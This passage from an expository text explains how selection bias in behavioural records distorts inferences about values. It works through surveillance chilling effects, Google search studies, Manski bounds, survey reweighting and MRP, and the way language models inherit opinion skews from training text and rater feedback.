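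Google searches show a smaller change. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries, having asked raters how sensitive each term was. Tucker's summary in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* says that US searches for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by around 5%. Tucker also reports a fall abroad, but StatsChat's *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a statistics blog post, describes the change as small but definite and confined to the United States.

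The data came from Google Trends, which reports a term's share of all searches, not the number of searches for it. If people searched for "dirty bomb" as often as before but searched more for everything else, the index would still fall. The fall may also have been brief. Penney recounts that Sören Preibusch looked at searches on Microsoft's Bing and found an immediate change in privacy-related behaviour that "faded quickly".

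People predict much larger changes when researchers ask them. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney's later survey, presented internet users with four hypothetical threats, one of them government surveillance. In Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017), Penney reports that 62% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain things online, including 22% who said "much less likely". Speaking exposes a person more than reading does, so the survey and the traffic data could both be right. But it is easy to say in a survey that one would be careful, and other research has found that people who say they worry about privacy often do little to protect it.

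Women and younger people were the most likely to censor themselves, according to Citizen Lab's *Jon Penney on the Chilling Effects of Online Surveillance* (2017). If they act as they say, a record made under surveillance will contain less of what they think, even if it contains as many of their accounts.

### What people search for when they are alone

Online searches are more private than public posts or answers to an interviewer. In *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, Stephens-Davidowitz (2014) used this privacy to study a prejudice that many people won't admit to. He calculated the share of Google searches from 2004 to 2007 that contained a common racial slur against Black people in each of 196 American media markets. He compared this share with the change in the Democratic vote between John Kerry's candidacy in 2004 and Barack Obama's in 2008.

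Obama did worse relative to Kerry where people had searched for the slur more often. A one-standard-deviation increase in the search rate was associated with a loss of about 1.5 percentage points. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that racial animus reduced Obama's share of the national vote by 4.2 percentage points in 2008 and 4.0 in 2012, compared with what he would have won if every area had been like the most tolerant ones. Survey-based estimates were between a third and two-thirds as large.

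The searches also differ from surveys in where they show prejudice. Stephens-Davidowitz compared each state's search rate with the share of its white respondents in the General Social Survey who supported a ban on interracial marriage. The two measures correlated at 0.6. In the survey, white people admitted to less prejudice in states where Kerry had done well, but the search rate had no significant relationship with Kerry's vote. Stephens-Davidowitz suggests that prejudice is less acceptable among Democrats, so they hide it more. Some of the difference also comes from noise in the survey, which asked only eight white people in Wyoming about the ban.

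The New Republic's *Study: Racism Cost Obama Millions of Votes. Unlikely.* objects that Democrats had been losing ground in the South and Appalachia since long before Obama, and that many liberal candidates would have produced a similar map. Stephens-Davidowitz partly answers this with polls from February 2008 that matched Obama and Hillary Clinton separately against the Republican John McCain. In states with high search rates, white voters favoured Obama less than Clinton. The relationship between search rates and the actual vote was also just as strong when he compared only areas within the same part of the country. A general drift away from Democrats is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

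Even if the estimate is right, it describes areas rather than individuals. Someone may search for the slur to find racist jokes, the word's history or a song. Stephens-Davidowitz acknowledges that searches do not correspond one-to-one to animus, so he relies on averages. If innocent searches are equally common everywhere, they raise the rate by the same amount in every area and cancel out when he compares areas.

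Innocent searches don't cancel out when a learner wants to know how common the prejudice is. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 searches look hostile in one town and 6 do in another. If all of them are hostile, the first town's rate of hostile searches is 1.7 times the second's. If 5 per 100,000 are innocent in both towns, it is 5 times the second's. The totals are consistent with both possibilities, and they don't show how many people made the searches. The word "porn" appeared in more American searches than "weather", although only about 20% of Americans told the General Social Survey that they had watched a pornographic film in the past year. Stephens-Davidowitz cites this as evidence that people are franker with Google. They may well be, but a modest number of people searching every day could also produce a very large total.

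People search for what they want to know or find, which may have little to do with what they value. A parent who looks up a drug may be afraid of it. Someone with a settled faith has less reason to search for arguments about God than someone who is wavering, so a learner that counted such searches could conclude that waverers are the most interested in religion. IZA World of Labor, a reference site on labour economics, notes that the meaning of a keyword can also change over time and between regions. In Stephens-Davidowitz's data, the share of searches containing "God" explains 65% of the variation between states in belief in God, even though the top search with that word was for the video game *God of War*. He could check the searches against survey figures on belief, but a learner with only the searches would not know which keywords to trust.

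The searches he studied also predate the Snowden disclosures. Searchers may then have felt hidden from both their neighbours and the state, and the later studies suggest that some stopped feeling hidden from the state.

### What people tell AI assistants

A search query contains a few words, while a conversation with an AI assistant may include the reason for asking. A user might explain that she wants to leave her husband, that she hasn't told anyone and that she worries about the children. Until recently, a learner had little chance of finding such an explanation in any log.

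Personal conversations make up a small share of chatbot use. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, but only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role play. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*, published in June 2025, put 2.9% of conversations with Claude in a wider category that included counselling, coaching, relationship advice, and companionship. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

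Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages, so a long talk about a divorce is one item in Anthropic's figures but may be thirty in OpenAI's. Both companies also sorted by topic, so a frightened question about a lump would probably count as health information. Even a small share of such a large log is a lot of material. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, and 1.9% of that is roughly 340 million.

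Both companies limited what their researchers could see. OpenAI removed personal details from messages and had software classify the messages, so nobody on the research team read them. Anthropic used a tool that has Claude summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and shows analysts only groups above a minimum size. This protects users, but it also removes concerns that few people share, and a rare concern is often one that people keep private. People outside the companies can see only totals, whereas a company that trains a model on its users' chats can use the chats themselves.

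People also decide what to tell an AI assistant. Someone who asks how to apologise to his brother may leave out what he did, or say he is asking for a friend. People with the most to lose from exposure, such as those who have broken the law or are hiding from a violent partner, have the strongest reason to say nothing. If news about surveillance can put some people off reading an encyclopaedia, news about who can read chat logs could make users more guarded.

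Whoever holds an AI assistant's logs can see part of its users' private lives, but mainly the part they want help with. People in difficult marriages, for example, have more reason to ask about them than people in happy ones. A learner that treated the logs as representative would conclude that marriages are unhappier than they are.

### Bounds on what nobody recorded

A learner that knows nothing about how people behave in private can still calculate upper and lower bounds on how much the missing acts could change its estimates. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from the late 1980s. His bounds start with no assumption about the missing data.

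Suppose a learner wants the share of decisions that are honest, and knows that 40% of decisions enter the record. Let r be the recorded share, p the honest share of recorded decisions and u the honest share of unrecorded ones. Then

true share = p · r + u · (1 − r)

The learner can count p, but u could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting u to each extreme gives

p · r ≤ true share ≤ p · r + (1 − r)

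If 70% of the recorded decisions are honest, the honest share of all decisions is between 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% and 28% + 60% = 88%. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, the utility of honesty minus that of dishonesty is then between −0.9 and 2.0, so the learner can't infer whether people lean towards honesty.

The width of the range is 1 − r, the unrecorded share, so adding entries narrows it only if they raise the share of decisions covered. With p at 70%, the record would have to cover more than 71% of decisions for the lower bound to exceed 50%. Calculating the range also requires knowing r. If r is known only to lie between 20% and 40%, the range widens to between 14% and 94%.

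Narrower ranges require assumptions about the unrecorded decisions:

| Added assumption | True share | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28–88% | The figure for coverage could be wrong |
| People are no more honest off the record than on it | 28–70% | Complaints and arrests put dishonesty on record, while most honest acts pass unnoticed |
| Neither kind of decision is more than twice as likely as the other to be recorded | 54–82% | The true factor could be 5 or 20 |
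| A second group is equally honest, with 80% of its decisions recorded and 60% of those honest | 48–68% | The groups may differ, or recording may change behaviour |
| People are exactly as honest off the record as on it | 70% | Some people behave better when others can see them |

The last row is the assumption a learner makes, usually implicitly, when it treats the record as representative. It gives a single number because it assumes that people behave the same in private as in public.

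To get the range for the factor of two, let h be the true share of decisions that are honest. Recorded honest decisions are 28% of all decisions and recorded dishonest ones are 12%, so the chance of being recorded is 0.28/h for an honest decision and 0.12/(1 − h) for a dishonest one. The first chance is twice the second when h is 54%, and half of it when h is 82%. This ratio of inclusion probabilities also determined the result in the quarrel example, and only evidence from outside the record can limit it.

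With a second group, the learner can combine two ranges. For example, a shop might have two branches, with the till recording 40% of staff decisions in one and 80% in the other. The second branch alone gives a range of 48% to 68%. If the staff of both branches are equally honest, the true share of honest decisions must lie in both ranges. Here the second branch's range lies inside the first's, so the combined range is still 48% to 68%. But a branch usually records more because it has more cameras, and cameras may make people more honest, in which case the two branches would not be equally honest.

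The data can sometimes reveal a failure of this kind. If the second branch recorded 95% of decisions and 96% of those were honest, its range would be about 91% to 96%, which doesn't overlap with the first branch's range of 28% to 88%. The data would then show that the two branches are not equally honest, but not whether the cameras had changed the staff's behaviour or the second branch had hired more honest people.

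None of these ranges accounts for people who refrained. The man never read the article about atheism, so it would not count towards the missing 60%. A log of every visit to the site would narrow the range to a single value, but it would still contain nothing about his curiosity.

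## Reweighting the record to match a population

Bounds on unrecorded behaviour are wide because they cover every possibility for what the people missing from a record value. Pollsters usually assume instead that missing people resemble recorded people who share their age, education and other measured traits. If that is true, an analyst can replace the range with a single figure by giving more weight to the kinds of people whom the record under-represents.

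### Dividing by the chance of being recorded

Weighting is simplest when the analyst knows every inclusion probability. In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed estimating a population total by dividing each recorded value by its chance of being recorded. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* writes their estimator as

estimated total = Σ yₖ / πₖ

Here yₖ is the value for person or act k, πₖ is its inclusion probability, and the sum runs over everything in the record. Someone with one chance in ten of entering the record counts as ten people. The estimate is right on average because k adds yₖ/πₖ with probability πₖ and zero otherwise, which averages to yₖ.

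In the quarrel example, people posted 20% of their quarrels and 1% of their calm disagreements, so each of the 20 posted quarrels counts as 5 and each of the 9 calm posts counts as 100. The weighted totals are 100 quarrels and 900 calm disagreements, which are the true numbers. A learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning can apply the same weights by multiplying the log-probability of each recorded act by 1/π, and will then infer that people prefer to stay calm.

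The weights work in this example, even though posting depends on whether there was a quarrel, because we know the chances of posting. A survey team knows the chance of selecting each household because it set that chance. Nobody sets the chances of behaviour entering a found record, so the analyst has to estimate them.

### Matching known totals

Poststratification estimates the chances by comparing the record with population totals. The analyst sorts people in the record into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree, and finds the average value in each cell. The final estimate is the average over cells, with each cell weighted by its size in the population:

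estimate = Σ Nⱼ ȳⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j in the population, nⱼ is the number of them in the record, and ȳⱼ is the average value among those nⱼ people. Each of them therefore gets a weight of Nⱼ/nⱼ. If the record has 50 of the 1,000 people in a cell, the method treats each of the 50 as having had a 5% chance of being in the record.

Suppose a population is half young and half old, and that 40% of the young and 80% of the old value privacy. The true share is 60%. A record of 1,000 people contains 900 young people, 360 of whom value privacy, and 100 old people, 80 of whom do. The raw share is 44%. Reweighting to match the population gives each young person a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each old person a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted number who value privacy is then 200 + 400 = 600 out of 1,000, the true 60%.

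Now suppose that, within each age group, people who prize privacy are also half as likely as others to enter the record. If the record is still 90% young, only 25% of its young people and 67% of its old people prize privacy, and the raw figure is 29%. The same age weights raise that figure only to 46%. They correct for the shortage of old people but not for the shortage of people who prize privacy within each age group, because everyone in an age group gets the same weight.

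This error can't be detected from the record alone, because the record would look the same if 25% of young people and 67% of old people really did prize privacy and only age affected inclusion, in which case 46% would be right. An analyst who knew about the factor of two could double the weight of everyone who prizes privacy, which restores the true 40% and 80% within the two age groups. Rescaling each group to half of the total then gives 60%. Models of selection on unseen traits are designed to estimate such factors, but they need further assumptions.

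Weighting can even increase the error. Suppose young people of all kinds are equally likely to enter the record, but old people who prize privacy mostly stay out, so that only 20% of the old people in the record prize privacy. The raw share of people who prize privacy is 38%. Age weights lower it to 30%, further from the truth, because they give more influence to the old people in the record, who are unlike most others their age.

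### What the weights assume

Poststratification works only if the data are missing at random given the measured traits, so that within each cell, people in the record have the same average value as people outside it. Adjusting for age was enough in the first version of the privacy example but not in the second. Adding traits makes the condition more plausible, but the traits that best explain who posts may be ones nobody measures, such as a liking for attention or the number of free evenings someone has.

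Every kind of person must also have some chance of entering the record. If nobody over 80 uses a platform, the analyst has no data from that age group to reweight. Analysts usually merge the empty group with a neighbouring one, for instance by counting people over 80 with people in their seventies. This works only if the two groups have similar values.

Reweighting also requires known population totals. Censuses count people by age, sex, education and region, but Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) report in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* that no American government survey measures party, ideology or religious affiliation. They took these traits from other surveys and used a statistical model to fill them in for people in a large census survey. For a target population such as all living adults, even basic totals may be rough in some countries.

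The same traits must appear in the record. Pollsters can ask people their age, but an observing learner may have to guess it from a username or a way of writing. Suppose that, in the first version of the privacy example, a classifier recognises every old person but mistakes 10% of the young for old. The "old" cell then has 190 people, 90 of them young. The share of the cell that prizes privacy drops from 80% to 61%, and the weighted estimate drops from 60% to 51%. A fairly small classification error has this large an effect because young people far outnumber old people in the record.

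### The price of large weights

Weighting makes an estimate noisier, because it relies more heavily on a few people. If everyone's value has the same variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ²·Σw²/(Σw)², where w is a person's weight. A simple random sample of k people has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size introduced by the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

k = (Σw)² / Σw²

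In the privacy example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 2,778, so k is 360. The 1,000 people give an estimate about as precise as 360 randomly chosen people would. If the record were 99% young, the 10 old people would each need a weight of 50, and k would fall to 40.

Analysts often cap large weights to limit this loss, accepting some bias in return for less random error. If the weight on each old person in the 90% young record is capped at 2, the effective sample size rises from 360 to 723. But old people then make up only 29% of the weighted total, and the estimate drops from 60% to 51%.

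Kish's formula can mislead when the weights are related to the quantity being measured. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2025) describes a sample of 50 mental health organisations in which those with more beds were more likely to be selected. By Kish's formula, the sample is as informative as about 8 organisations chosen at random. But larger organisations also spend more, and a formula that accounts for this gives a figure of about 70 for estimating total spending.

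The formula also measures only random error, whereas the effective sample size from Meng's identity includes bias. In the second version of the privacy example, k is still 360, which gives the weighted estimate of 46% a usual margin of error of about 5 points. The true figure of 60% is outside that range.

### Thin cells and the Xbox poll

If an analyst uses more traits, people in the same cell are more likely to be alike, but each cell contains fewer of them. Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) deals with this by using a model to predict the average in each cell. In the first step, the analyst fits a logistic regression in which a person's log-odds of, for instance, supporting a candidate are a baseline plus an adjustment for each trait:

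log-odds = baseline + a(sex) + a(age) + a(education) + a(state) + …

The model assumes that the adjustments for a trait, such as one for each state, come from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's width from the data. This pulls an adjustment towards zero when the record contains few people from that group. The estimate for a state with 20 respondents will stay close to the national pattern, while the estimate for a state with 20,000 can depart from it.

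In the second step, the model predicts support in every cell, including cells with no one in the record. If the baseline is 0 and the adjustments are +0.3 for women, −0.4 for people over 65 and +2 for Democrats, the log-odds for older Democratic women are 1.9, or 87% support. In the last step, the analyst averages the predictions using the population size of each cell, as in ordinary poststratification. (Asking a language model to answer as a member of each group would replace only the first two steps.)

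*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known success of MRP with a skewed sample. For the last 45 days of the 2012 American presidential campaign, users of Microsoft's Xbox console could say each day how they would vote. The study's 2013 preprint reports 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of these respondents but 47% of voters, and 18- to 29-year-olds made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters.

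The raw answers pointed to a landslide for the Republican, Mitt Romney. The *Literary Digest* had made a similar error in 1936, when more than two million postal responses pointed to a landslide for Alf Landon, who lost every state but two.

Xbox users gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote before their first poll. These traits combine into 176,256 cells, about one for every two respondents. Wang and colleagues took the size of each cell from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters, because the government's population survey does not ask about party. The day before the election, their estimate of support for Barack Obama was within 0.6 percentage points of his share of the two-party vote. The median error across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., was 1.8 points.

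The method also did well for people who rarely use an Xbox. It put Obama's support among women aged 65 and over at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. This estimate relied heavily on the model, which had no term for being both old and female, so age shifted the log-odds of supporting Obama equally for men and women. Among the 30 largest groups defined by two traits, the largest error was 7 points, for white moderates.

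I think the choice of traits explains much of this success. Many people vote for the same party in successive elections, so a person's party and previous vote are good predictors of their next vote. The researchers only had to assume that gamers who had voted for Obama and called themselves Democrats think like other such voters, rather than that young male gamers think like other young men. Few values have such a good predictor. To do the same for privacy, an analyst would need to know how much each person in the record had cared about privacy a few years earlier, and how common each level of concern had been in the whole population.

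Adjusting for traits closely tied to an opinion can also correct some of the bias that arises when the opinion itself affects who responds. Gelman, one of the researchers on the Xbox study, has said that people answer polls more readily when their candidate is doing well, which makes small shifts in opinion look large. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox answers for party as well as demographic traits, and concluded that much of the apparent movement came from changes in who was answering. If people post more when their side is winning, a learner that follows a record over time could likewise mistake a change in who is posting for a change in opinion. It could correct for this only if it knew which side each person was on.

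### How much bias remains in opt-in polls

Pollsters have tested weighting on many questions besides voting. Mercer and colleagues, at the Pew Research Center, used more than 30,000 interviews from three companies whose online panels anyone can join. High-quality government surveys provided benchmarks for 24 of the questions, such as whether people smoke, own their home or volunteer. Before weighting, the answers differed from the benchmarks by 8.4 percentage points on average.

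The researchers compared three methods of weighting. Raking needs only a separate population total for each trait. It adjusts the weights to get the proportions of the sexes right, then those of the education groups, and repeats these steps until every total fits, because each adjustment can disturb the others. Propensity weighting trains a model to distinguish panel members from the population, and gives larger weights to panel members who look more like the population. Matching draws 1,500 people from a model of the population, finds the most similar panel member for each, and discards the rest of the panel.

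Each method used either demographic traits alone or demographic traits plus party, ideology, voter registration and whether someone was an evangelical Christian. The table gives the average remaining error in percentage points.

| Method | Demographics, 2,000 interviews | Demographics, 8,000 interviews | With political traits, 2,000 interviews | With political traits, 8,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
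| Raking | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weighting | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Matching | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

Even the best adjustment left an error of 6.0 points, only about 30% less than the original. The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of method, and quadrupling the sample hardly reduced the error. With raking on all the traits, the reported margin of error fell from 1.8 points to 0.5 as the sample grew, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

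The 30% figure may understate what weighting can do for a found record. The panel companies had already used quotas to give their samples similar demographic profiles, which left less for the demographic weights to correct. Mercer and colleagues also did not test MRP, although their results suggest that a better method would help less than a better choice of traits to weight on.

The benefit varied greatly by topic. On questions about political engagement, such as whether people had voted, weighting on all the traits cut the average error from 22.3 points to 10.6. On personal finances, adding the political traits made the estimates slightly worse. Adding them also lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, from 51% to 46%. A learner that adjusted its record only for age, sex and education would have reported majority support, possibly with no sign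 of a problem.

Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) repeated the comparison with newer samples and 28 benchmarks. The weighted opt-in samples had an average error of 5.8 points, compared with 2.6 for panels recruited by random sampling. All three opt-in samples estimated the result of the 2020 presidential election with average errors below 2 points. But on average they overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. So accurate election estimates, such as those from the Xbox poll, are weak evidence that the same sample would be accurate about anything else.

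Some of these errors have nothing to do with who joined the panels. Weighting assumes that people's answers are true, and *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) cites evidence that many answers in opt-in surveys are inaccurate. Pew's opt-in samples also overstated food allergies and workers' compensation. People who click "yes" without reading would produce such errors, though people who receive benefits may also be more eager to join paid panels.

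Weights can't correct for audience effects either. In the office where staff praise overtime only in meetings, an analyst who weighted them perfectly by age and rank would still conclude that they like overtime.

### Weighting comparisons between wines

An analyst can also weight options instead of people, giving more weight to choices involving options that people rarely saw. Tobias Schnabel and colleagues applied inverse probability weighting to recommender systems in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), which treats showing someone an item like giving a patient a drug. Only some people receive the item or the drug, and the analyst has to model why.

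Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, apply the idea to 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of a Taiwanese online wine shop between 2021 and 2024. They group the wines into categories by region, grape and price. If a customer bought from one category and not from another, they record that the customer prefers the first. The logistic rule gives the probability of each preference from the difference in utility between the two categories. Utility depends on region, grape and price, and on hidden factors that they estimate from which customers buy similar wines.

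To correct for exposure, the model assumes that each category j has a chance πⱼ of being available to a customer and considered by them, and that this chance depends only on the category's traits. It also assumes that the chance of a customer considering both j and another category k is πⱼ·πₖ. The model fits the πs to the number of customers for whom each comparison appears in the data, then weights each comparison's log-probability by 1/(πⱼ·πₖ). If a famous Bordeaux category has π = 0.8, a mid-range one 0.5 and an obscure one 0.05, a comparison between the first two gets a weight of 2.5, and one between the famous and the obscure category gets 25.

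In practice, the program draws comparisons at random, choosing those with large weights more often, and adjusts the utilities a little after each draw. This has the same effect as weighting but is faster with so many comparisons.

The assumption that item traits explain exposure is doubtful for an online shop. If the shop recommends Burgundy to people who have bought Burgundy, exposure depends on the customer's taste as well as the wine, and the comparisons are missing not at random. But the model gives a Burgundy enthusiast and someone who buys only cheap Chilean reds the same chance of having considered an expensive Burgundy.

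The exposure estimates also come from purchases, not from a log of what customers saw. A customer provides a comparison between two categories when they bought from exactly one of them. If 2% of customers buy from each category, independently, about 4% provide a comparison. That figure would be the same whether every customer had looked at both categories and nearly all had disliked them, or hardly anyone had come across either. The model therefore can't separate low exposure from low appeal.

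Another difficulty is that both possible results of a comparison get the same weight. Suppose an analyst weighted the streaming service's log this way, with its 50 choices of a documentary and 950 of a thriller. Any weight would multiply both numbers, leaving the odds at 1 to 19. Such weights affect the result only when the model can't fit every pair exactly and must fit some more closely than others. To correct the odds within a pair, the analyst would have to discard the 900 visits on which viewers saw only thrillers. The wine data don't record which categories a customer saw, so every category the customer did not buy counts as rejected, including any the customer never saw.

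### Predicting purchases and recovering preferences

To test the model, Chen, Fuh and Tsai held out the purchases from one randomly chosen day of each week and tried to predict which categories each customer would buy for the first time. They compared the model's recommendations with a list of the most popular categories the customer had not yet tried. The model's first suggestion was right for 4.1% of customers, compared with 3.0% for the popularity list. Its top ten suggestions included an average of 9.1% of the new categories a customer went on to buy, compared with 7.6% for the list.

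This improvement does not show that the weights helped, because the researchers did not report results for the full model without them. They did test the model with only the wines' traits and with only the hidden factors, and both versions did worse than the popularity list. All of the gain could have come from combining traits with hidden factors, or from giving different customers different recommendations.

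Even if the weights had improved the predictions, they might not have brought the model any closer to customers' preferences. The held-out purchases came from the same shop in the same weeks, so they also depended on which wines the shop put in front of people, and a model can score well by learning that pattern.

Correcting for exposure can even make predictions worse. On the streaming service, viewers like documentaries and thrillers equally but see documentaries on only a tenth of their visits. A learner that ignores exposure predicts 50 documentary choices in the next 1,000 visits, which is right if the service changes nothing. A learner that has correctly inferred equal preferences, but has no information about what the service will show, predicts 500. The first learner predicts more accurately despite having inferred the wrong preferences, but its prediction would be far too low if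 the service started showing documentaries on every visit.

Prediction would be a better test if the held-out choices came from customers shown a random selection of wines, because which wines each customer saw would then not depend on popularity or past purchases.

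## Language models trained on the record

The wine model could score well by learning which bottles the shop tended to show people. Developers first train large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, on a similar task with a far larger record. The models learn to predict each next word in text from websites, books and forums. When people then ask a model about opinions and values, its answers depend partly on who wrote that text.

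### How text frequencies become answers

During training, a model pays a penalty for each word equal to −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If p(x | c) is the share of times that word x follows context c in the text, the average penalty for that context is

penalty = −Σ p(x | c) · log q(x | c)

The average penalty is smallest when q, the probability the model gives a word, equals p, the word's frequency in the text. Suppose "the death penalty is" appears 1,000 times, followed by "wrong" 600 times and "right" 400 times. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.67. At 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.98. So training rewards a model for reproducing the frequencies in the text, regardless of what share of people hold each view. Long passages rarely repeat word for word, so a real model has to generalise from similar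 ones and matches the frequencies only roughly.

The formula has no term for authors, so a model trained on posts learns how common a view is among posts rather than among people. Suppose ten opponents of a new road write 30 posts each and 90 other people write one each, 30 of them against it. Only 40% of the people oppose the road, but the model will learn something close to 85%. Output on TikTok and Twitter is so concentrated that the error could be large wherever prolific writers hold unusual views.

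When developers publish a model's training data, researchers can compare the political stances in it with those in the model's answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for three families of open models with separate training texts in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They used a classifier to count how many sampled documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state. They also gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions, and sampled 30 answers to every version. The stances in the documents and in the answers had an average correlation of 0.88.

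Each correlation is based on only eight policies, so the uncertainty is wide. The 95% interval for the model Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and the correlation for Pythia was not significant. The training texts also took very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably correlate well with another model's training text too. Ceron and colleagues note that they have not shown that changing the text would change the answers.

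### A second sample of people

A model trained only to continue text is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on example conversations and then, usually, on ratings. In a common method, raters see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use the logistic rule to turn these picks into a reward r for each reply. They then adjust the model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The best compromise is

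new probability ∝ old probability · exp(r / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model is equally likely to give reply A or reply B, and 70% of raters prefer A. The difference in reward is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With λ = 1, the new model gives reply A 70% of the time, which matches the raters. With λ = 0.2, it gives reply A 99% of the time. A small λ makes sense for an assistant, since few users want the worse reply three times in ten, but it turns a majority among the raters into near unanimity in the model.

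The people who rate a model's replies are a different sample from the people who wrote its training text. A company recruits the raters, pays them and tells them what a good reply looks like, so their choices reflect its instructions as well as their own values. The raters may include people who never post, but so few people rate replies that whole groups can be missing.

The other material in this stage can be skewed too. The pre-training text that Ceron and colleagues sampled had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the two later training sets for one of the models, OLMo 3, the ratios were 6.3 and 4.5 to 1, although a smaller share of the documents in those sets was political. The model's answers already leaned left before it was trained on these two sets.

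### The 2023 comparison with Pew surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find out whose opinions language models express, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its nine models are long out of date. The study compared the models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option.

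Their score uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move along the scale, that turns one distribution into the other. With N options, the score for a question is

score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

and the final score is the average over questions. A perfect match scores 1. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" loses less than one that answers "not at all".

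Base models, trained only on text, came closest to moderates and people with lower incomes. OpenAI's models with further training came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. The table gives scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, a later model trained on ratings.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
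| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model scored lower for every group in the table, including the liberals it most resembled. It often put more than 99% of its probability on one option, as expected from the small-λ example, whereas real liberals disagree with one another.

The score also favours models that spread their probability across the options. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options. A model that puts everything on the group's favourite option scores 0.67, while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.83 without using any information about the group. This may be why ada, a small base model, had the highest score of all nine models for every ideological and income group. Santurkar and colleagues also found that telling models which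 group to imitate usually improved their match, with ada as the exception.

The shift towards liberal and educated groups fits what OpenAI had published about the raters for InstructGPT, an earlier model. Those raters were mostly young, often had degrees and included almost nobody over 65, an age group that all nine models matched poorly. But OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models, so Santurkar and colleagues do not claim that the raters caused the shift. A model from AI21 Labs also had further training but still resembled the base models.

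### Scores of later models

The closest later test, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), uses a similar score on 1,506 questions from the same 15 Pew polls. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. This gap of 0.047 is about the size of text-davinci-003's gap of 0.038 between liberals and conservatives, though party and ideology divide people differently. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) gives GPT-5 the highest average match of the models it tested, at 0.86, with large differences between countries. Because that study covers people in many countries, its figure doesn't show that GPT-5 matches American opinion better than GPT-4.1 does.

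*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including the Pew questions. A model scores 0 if it spreads its prediction evenly over the options and 100 if it matches the human answers perfectly. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Larger models did better, so more recent ones may score higher.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with versions that had further training. The further-trained versions scored up to 40 points higher on questions where most people agree, but lower where opinion was most divided. This supports the idea that later training concentrates a model's answers. However, the researchers read probabilities directly from the base models and asked the further-trained versions to state percentages, so some of the difference in scores may come from the difference in method.

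### Answering as a member of a group

Text often contains clues about its author. A model learns what tends to follow "As a retired farmer, I think", so users can ask it to answer as a retired farmer. Researchers might therefore correct for the skew in the text by asking the model to answer as a member of each group, then weighting the answers by each group's share of the population. Poststratification applies the same weighting to the average response of each group in a survey.

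The correction works only if the model is right about each group. It learns about old people from the old people who write, especially those who write a lot, and from what younger people write about them. Weighting by age can't remove the bias from either source.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models against real answers to the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes in many countries. They gave each model a respondent's demographic traits and asked it to predict that person's answer to a question. For comparison, they built a lookup table of the most common answer among other people with similar traits. On the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best model matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best model 27.7%.

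The models did much better on totals. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for the probability of each option, the pooled answers to the American questions came close to the real distribution. But the models exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' real attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

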